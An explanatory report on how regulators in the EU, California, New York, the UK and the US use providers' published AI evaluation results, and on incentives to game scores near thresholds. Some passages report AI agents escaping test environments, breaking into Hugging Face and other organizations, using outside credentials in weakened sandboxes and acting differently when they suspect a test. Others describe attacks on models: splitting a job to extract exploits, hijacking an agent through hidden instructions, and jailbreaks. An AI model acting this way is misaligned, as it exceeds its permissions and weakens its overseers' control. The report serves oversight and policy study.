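# How Regulators Use Published AI Evaluation Results, and How Providers Respond

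## What are AI evaluation results, and who uses them?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Providers, the companies that develop models and place them on the market, run most of these tests themselves and publish some of the results. Engineers first used the tests to track their own progress. Public authorities now also use the results as evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or could escape its developers' control.

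The term "AI evaluation" has no settled definition. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, describes a narrow usage that covers only tests on the model and its outputs, and a broad one that also includes the model's effects on users and society. Most results that providers publish at release fit the narrow usage, because the public has hardly used the model by then.

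### Four kinds of test

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as a shared framework for comparing models. An example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions, some with images, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 0.58. Human experts averaged 0.221. Outscoring experts on these questions does not show that the model can get a novice through the laboratory work.

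In red teaming, people attack a model to find its flaws. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, trying to make it reproduce exploits (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for publicly known vulnerabilities. The testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the job into requests that each looked harmless and using a second, less capable model to help. A red-team result is therefore partly an account of what the attackers did, and it depends on their skill and patience.

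A human uplift study measures how much better people perform with a model than without it. The best design randomly assigns people to use either the model or ordinary tools, but providers often run less controlled studies. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the firm Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the study could not test this because every team had the model.

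In an agent task, the tester gives the model tools, a goal and time, then checks whether it reached the goal. In one that Anthropic built with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, the model starts from 50 categories of crash in Firefox 147 and must turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, Claude Mythos 5 in 221 and Claude Opus 5 in 131. The top success rate of 98% measures skill at only one stage of an attack, because the set-up leaves out the browser's process sandbox and other layers of defense that a real attacker would have to beat. Mozilla had also already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox.

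### When a low score is good news

The virology and Firefox tests are capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help cause harm, so a low score is reassuring. A safeguard evaluation measures whether protections hold, so a high score is reassuring. One example is Anthropic's harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, to which the model gave no answer that furthered the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on its own, below Mythos 5's 97.09%. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer website, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%. Both Fable 5.1 scores are correct, so a reader needs to know which set-up produced a score to interpret it.

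A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question gets the same zero on a capability test as a model that does not know the answer. If an attacker could persuade the model to answer, that zero understates the risk. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They switch off its refusals, supply tools, allow it time to reason and refine their instructions. For red teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons, Anthropic took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which had no harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

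Technical settings also affect scores. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning modes. With the update, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the shift meaningful. That is probably right, but then a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two models deserves little weight either.

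### From the test team to the public

Providers publish results mainly in a system card, a public document that describes a model and reports its evaluation results. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, is more than 200 pages long and covers topics ranging from weapons knowledge to spreadsheet work. Anthropic ran most of the tests in it. Outside testers also contribute, on terms that the provider partly sets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined the later Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access for its capability tests. METR drafted the summary for that model's card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

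OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate parts for capabilities and safeguards. In one capability test, OpenAI gave the new models vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In tests by the security firm Irregular, however, no model broke into a fully protected target. OpenAI weighed the evidence and judged that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a threshold in the company's own risk framework.

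Regulators can read the card on the day it appears. The EU's AI Office also receives a fuller safety document, the Model Report, from companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers plan for regulators to read their results. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, for example, sets out how the company assesses and reduces large-scale risks. Anthropic says the framework is how it meets both California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code, and it tested Mythos 5.1 against the framework's thresholds.

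The Chrome result led OpenAI to tighten the default limits on customers' risky security requests. Infobae reports that the company admitted this blocks some legitimate research and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. The same kind of figure also helps to sell models, because security teams want the ability that worries regulators. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2, it advertised that the model had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities.

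Large customers do not rely on the provider's figures alone. In Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Deloitte Consulting's chief information officer reports that Opus 5.5 caught 72% of known bugs in the firm's code reviews, compared with 56% for Opus 5. Launch material also differs in tone from the system card. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), announces the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioral audit, a suite of thousands of simulated scenarios. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often among the models compared as agents with production safeguards off.

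Investors can also get a different impression of a result than readers of the model card do. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a doubling of the pace of its AI progress due to AI itself. In the card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company wrote that it did not believe internal use of the model had this effect. The commentator thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's own estimate was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so a doubling could not be ruled out. By the same account, Anthropic told prospective shareholders a day after the release that it had met the threshold. It did so in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public. The two statements are compatible because the threshold applies where the company observes or expects such a speed-up, and Anthropic based its decision on future models.

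The press condenses these results. The headline of Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) includes one of the card's findings. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The article also reports that the new model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict. Commentators also praise and criticize providers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on OpenAI's card, thezvi praised the company for openly rating Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, so a provider can gain some goodwill by publishing an alarming result.

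### The public bodies

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act and can evaluate them itself. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the state's disaster agency (the Office of Emergency Services) receives reports of serious AI safety incidents, and the Attorney General can sue providers.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work through voluntary agreements with AI providers. They are not regulators in this sense, since neither can fine a provider or forbid a release, but officials with those powers may use their technical findings. The British institute is a research body in the government's science and technology department that tests AI models. It examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes its evaluations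 of GPT-6 Astra's alignment and of how well overseers can monitor the model. The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency.

### What happens to a measure under pressure

Once officials act on a number, the people who can influence it have a reason to do so. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described the problem in *Problems of Monetary Management* in 1975. Central banks had noticed that some measures of the money supply moved with the wider economy, and they tried to steer the economy by controlling those measures. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

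The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view by studying social programs. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second half of Campbell's law, which has no counterpart in Goodhart's, is that the indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime, during which police forces under-recorded crimes and moved others into less serious categories. Another was schools making test scores the goal of teaching.

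Both laws describe tendencies, so pressure on a measure may still do some good. A provider whose results attract attention can respond by making real improvements, gaming the evaluations, or changing what it tests or publishes.

Real improvement means that the score rises because the model or its protections got better. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a likely case, although OpenAI was responding to an outside tester, not a regulator. SecureBio gained access on October 26. With OpenAI's separate screening software switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused to help with a task about evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout,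 so the update repaired a second line of defense. A perfect score on the test that prompted the repair does not show how the model handles other kinds of dangerous requests.

Gaming an evaluation means raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of a developer who trains a model on the questions that will later be used to assess it, and compares this to seeing an exam paper in advance.

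A provider can change what outsiders learn about a model by changing which tests it runs or publishes, even if the model and its individual scores stay the same. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic dropped a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberGym because it had become saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the test to tell them apart. It also replaced a test on influence operations with a broader one, and announced that it would retire SecureBio's automated DNA-screening test because a good score may not mean that the designed DNA would work in a laboratory. These are sound technical reasons, and there is little reason to suspect concealment in the last case, since Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses and Anthropic is therefore giving up a figure that made its model look safe. Outsiders would find this harder to judge if a provider withdrew a test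 without publishing a final score.

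## How do regulators use evaluation results?

Some regulators can require a provider to explain why a test has disappeared from a system card, while most readers can only ask. Regulators can use evaluation results to choose which providers to question, check a provider's statements against its evidence, compel it to supply more information, test the model themselves, order changes, and impose fines, in increasing order of force. In the EU, the European Commission holds all of these powers. By early December 2026, it had gone no further than demanding information, and there was no public record of any regulator penalizing a provider over an evaluation result.

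### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the central duty, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms that concern the Commission, among them chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

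Article 55 sets no pass mark. A provider can stay within the law even if its model shows alarming ability in a test, as long as the provider assessed the risk properly and reduced it. A regulator who wants to act on a bad score therefore has to show a fault in how the provider handled the risk.

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In between, its AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials describe these talks as their first tool of choice and expect to continue or intensify them now that they can also enforce the duties. Much of regulators' use of evaluation results therefore happens in private.

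### Choosing whom to question

The AI Office has to be selective because few of its staff can read a technical safety report. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the number working on AI safety at 40. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the Office's own team.

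A worrying evaluation result could start a case at the Office in several ways. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whose role the European Commission describes in *AI Scientific Panel*, can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Companies that build products on a model can also file complaints, and employees can use a whistleblower tool.

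In the cases known so far, evaluation scores seem to have mattered less than incidents and missing paperwork. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that providers had reported incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

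### Checking statements against evidence

The Office mainly uses the Model Report to check a provider's statements. Signatories of the Code of Practice must submit one for each model with systemic risk, although a single report can cover closely related models. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is the standard way to show compliance with Article 55. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

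Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the provider must use the report to explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed. It must also name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail, and describe how it decided to release the model, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

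The evidence comes under Measure 7.3. The provider must supply all evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks, and explain:

- how it ran each evaluation, what the tasks were and how it scored them;
- how it elicited the model's full ability;
- how the scores compare with human performance, where there is a human baseline, and across model versions and test settings;
- how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the fully elicited model.

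With this material, the Office can check the reasoning behind a provider's conclusion. Suppose a provider justifies a release by pointing to a low score on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The Office can look up which version of the model was tested and whether the provider had switched off the model's refusals. It can also read some of the answers to see whether the model got the questions wrong or refused to answer them.

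The Office can read answers because the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider must also include any trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps in a task, that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Five samples will usually expose a fault that runs through a whole test, but they are likely to miss a rare one. If one output in 20 is faulty, five random samples will miss the fault about 77% of the time, and the Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when the provider's argument relies heavily on a test's result. Because the provider draws the samples, the check also depends on the draw being random.

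Measure 7.4 requires the provider to include any available reports from external evaluators and independent security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The provider must also explain why it chose the external evaluators, or justify having used none. Under Measure 7.3, it describes the access and resources that evaluators received, unless it arranges for them to tell the Office directly. This information helps officials judge how much weight to give an evaluation that found no problems. For instance, METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 provided a different kind of assurance than several months would have.

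Signatories must give the Office the report by the time they place the model on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. They do not have to wait for approval. If the Office believes a provider is acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version. The interim version must contain the justification from Measure 7.2 but need not contain the evaluation results from Measure 7.3. The Office may therefore have the provider's justification without the evaluation results for about three weeks after a release.

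Providers also have to update the report when something materially undermines their case for release. The Code's examples include a near miss, access to new tools, and better evaluation methods that suggest the original assessment was wrong. Providers must normally send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

The weakness of this arrangement is that providers produce nearly all of the evidence. An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups argues that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify evaluation results itself (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

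### Compelling more information

If dialogue and the Model Report leave questions open, the European Commission can use *Article 91* to request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Article 55, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider remains fully responsible for the answers even if its lawyers supply them.

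The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office. That date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Virkkunen said on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives August 29, which cannot be right because the press was already covering the requests on August 26.

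The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the training data summaries that providers must publish. It sent separate questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

The safety questions were more about the conditions that make scores believable than about the scores themselves. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how much access developers gave external evaluators and what developers did with outside safety recommendations. It also asked how they monitored models after release and how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin,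 2026).

Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, but Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing without mentioning external evaluators. The Code also allows a provider to go without them if it can justify doing so, so a provider that refused to use outside testers could argue that it had complied. The Commission can still reasonably ask how much access a tester had, since that affects how much weight the results deserve.

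The requests were headed "Simple request for information", but Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to answer them. For some AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. According to Euractiv, the Commission would fine a provider of a general-purpose model for not answering only if it also ignored a second request.

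The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen confirmed on October 9 that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

On November 6 the Office sent both companies further questions about the summer's incidents. In one incident, two OpenAI models being tested powered more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. ECO reports that the Commission asked how many such incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their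 risk assessment and security practices in response.

In its November questions, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This comes close to acting on published evaluation results, because providers already publish test results on the subject, including the British evaluations in the GPT-6 Astra system card. An unfavorable finding of this kind can now lead a regulator to formally question a provider, even when the provider disclosed it voluntarily.

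It is unclear whether the Commission can penalize anyone for the summer's incidents. The AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and the lawyers in Constantin's article argue that this exemption covers the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code partly supports this second view, since its signatories accept that they should assess risk throughout development, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot narrow an exemption in the Act.

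### Testing the model, ordering changes and fining

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. It can do so if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Until August 2026, officials had to rely on providers to give access voluntarily. In May of that year, the Commission was still hoping that Anthropic would give it access to the Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

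Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A provider's own alarming test result does not meet this condition by itself, but it may well lead the Commission to begin an evaluation. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before issuing an order, it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

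Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission must first find that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request properly, refused access for an evaluation, or disobeyed an order under Article 93.

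An evaluation result could lead to a fine, although a bad score is not itself grounds for one. A provider might give the Commission a misleading figure, or omit an unfavorable test when the Commission has asked for all of them. It might also publish a result that reveals a serious risk and then do nothing about it. A misleading or incomplete reply would probably be easier to prove, because the Commission would only have to compare it with the provider's internal records. To fine a provider for failing to address a risk, the Commission would have to show that the provider's response fell short of what the law requires, and experts disagree about how much mitigation is enough.

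The Commission has not used any of these stronger powers on a general-purpose model, as far as the public record shows. On December 4, 2026, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Opening proceedings would be politically risky because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, has the opposite worry. Soares quotes Touzet, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

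### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, gives their results and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. The act defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

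The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, including models it may never release. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

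The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own published safety framework. Because of the last of these, a test result can create a legal obligation if the framework commits the company to certain safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. The same rule also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The law does not let California's officials test a model or block its release, and companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, so the state has less evidence to check than the AI Office does.

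New York's RAISE Act nearly gave evaluation results a stronger role. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a bad test result could have been central evidence that a developer had broken that ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended act drops the ban and follows California's approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York has not yet been able to enforce it.

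At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Auditors could eventually check evaluation results in a way that the state laws do not provide for. However, the deadlines are voluntary, so a company that misses one faces embarrassment but no fine.

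### Government tests as advice

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test a provider's models in depth but cannot punish the provider. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter cited the British institute as an example for the EU to follow. They noted that it had recruited leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind although it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

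OpenAI gave an example in a September 2025 account of its cooperation with both bodies. The American center tested ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks for users, and found two new security vulnerabilities. By combining these with an attack that hijacks the agent through hidden instructions, the testers could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

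The British institute tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent, and later GPT-5, from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unusual access, including unpublished details of the safeguards and versions of the models without the normal refusals. The testers submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI repaired some of its software, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content.

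In both cases the provider had invited the testers and wanted their findings, which helps explain why the repairs were so fast. It is unclear whether a company would be as open with testers who could fine it. The account is also OpenAI's own, and a company has little reason to publicize recommendations it rejected.

CAISI can also test a model without its developer's help if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. In September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious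 instructions an attacker had planted in their tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the findings to warn Americans against relying on foreign AI. CAISI could not require DeepSeek to fix anything, so the evaluation served mainly as advice to people deciding whether to use the models.

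## Where does a score decide a provider's duties?

A Chinese standard sets percentages that a chatbot has to reach, and the EU Code of Practice exempts a model from some checks if it scores no higher than an older one. EU law also ties duties to the amount of computing used in training, and presumes that a model carries systemic risk once it reaches a certain amount. Article 55 of the AI Act sets no pass mark, and CAISI's figures on DeepSeek changed nobody's legal duties.

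### Why a line attracts more pressure than a published score

If a duty begins at a score of 52%, a drop from 53% to 51% can decide whether a provider has to pay for outside testers or hold back a release. The same drop hardly matters to a provider that only has to publish its score. A provider's gain from distorting its score is roughly the cost of the duty multiplied by the reduction in the chance of incurring it.

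A capability test might have 200 questions and trigger extra safeguards at a score of 52%, or 104 right answers. A model's true score is the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of similar questions. If the true score is 50%, the test score will typically differ from it by about 3.5 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200)). The cut-off is only 2 points above the true score, so the model has about a 31% chance of triggering the safeguards by luck. A model with a true score of 54% has about a 26% chance of scoring below the cut-off.

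If the provider of the 54% model puts less work into elicitation and the model performs like a 50% model, the chance of extra safeguards falls from 74% to 31%. The same four-point drop would make almost no difference to a model at 30% or 80%, so the temptation to do less elicitation is strongest for providers of the few models near the threshold.

A longer test still leaves providers with a reason to use weak elicitation. With 2,500 questions, the standard error shrinks to one point and luck matters much less. But weak elicitation then works more reliably, because lowering the score by the same four points cuts the chance of extra safeguards from about 98% to about 2%. A provider that can repeat the test and choose a result needs an even smaller reduction.

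The threshold on a safeguard evaluation is a minimum score, so a provider just below it has a strong reason to improve its protections. Emission limits give carmakers the same mixture of motives. Whether a threshold does good therefore depends largely on whether real improvement is easier than the alternatives.

### The EU's computing threshold

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) in total. Its provider then has the duties in Article 55. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, but can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

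A provider cannot lower its computing total by testing carelessly, but it can plan a training run that stops just short of the threshold or dispute which computing counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address the same problem in a proposal to cap the computing that companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it. They would count doubtful activities, because they think counting harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI.

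The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computing used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
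- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

Evaluation results are only one item on this list, and the Commission weighs the items together. A provider therefore gains less from lowering its score by a few points than it would under a fixed cut-off, but the decision is also harder to predict.

A fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them well behind the most capable models. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption,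 and explore thresholds based on capability.

California's threshold of 10^26 operations, by contrast, may be too high to cover some capable models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, those models fall outside California's rules for releasing a frontier model, however capable they are.

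### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code comes closer to letting an evaluation score decide a provider's duties. Under Appendix 2, a provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular systemic risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment, with its Model Report already at the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, which is presumed under the Code for the provider's own models, and have no other reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

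The comparison then has three parts:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could bring about the risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks. These must cover both general capabilities and the capabilities behind the risk in question.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or protections that could materially increase the risk, and has no other grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

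The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially raise the risk. It must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainties such as measurement error.

If a model qualifies for the exemption on a systemic risk, independent external evaluators do not have to test it for that risk. The provider also does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies on every systemic risk, the provider does not have to update the report every six months either. It still has to write the report and explain in it how the model meets the conditions. These reduced duties seem reasonable for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already examined. But a low score can qualify a model for the exemption, which removes the outside testers who might have noticed that the score was low because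 of weak elicitation.

Read literally, the benchmark condition would be very hard to meet. If two models are equally capable, the newer one will score higher on about half of all tests by chance. Ignoring ties, there is only about a 1 in 32 chance that it scores higher on none of five independent tests. Providers will therefore have to rely on the margin of error, which the Code does not quantify. If two models with true scores near 50% each answer a separate set of 200 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so a provider could plausibly dismiss a real five-point gain as noise. Testing both models on the same questions, or using more questions, usually reduces this uncertainty.

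Small allowances could also add up. If a model that scores two points above its reference could itself become the next reference, scores could rise ten points over five generations without any single step standing out. The rule that a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment should prevent this, as long as the AI Office does not accept a shortened assessment as a full one. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or take on the duties it had skipped.

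The Code uses a looser comparison for security. A provider need not protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief could download the better model instead. However, the Code does not prescribe benchmarks for the comparison, and the threshold rises whenever another company releases a more capable downloadable model.

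### Tiers that providers set themselves

The Code generally leaves the provider to decide how much risk is too much. Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to define measurable tiers of systemic risk based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The signatory's safety framework must describe the protections each tier requires and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The provider must also apply a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.

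A provider that sets its own tiers can redraw a tier or change its requirements as a model approaches it. Measurement error gives the provider more discretion. For example, the uncertainty range for Anthropic's estimate of its speed-up from AI included values above and below the company's own threshold.

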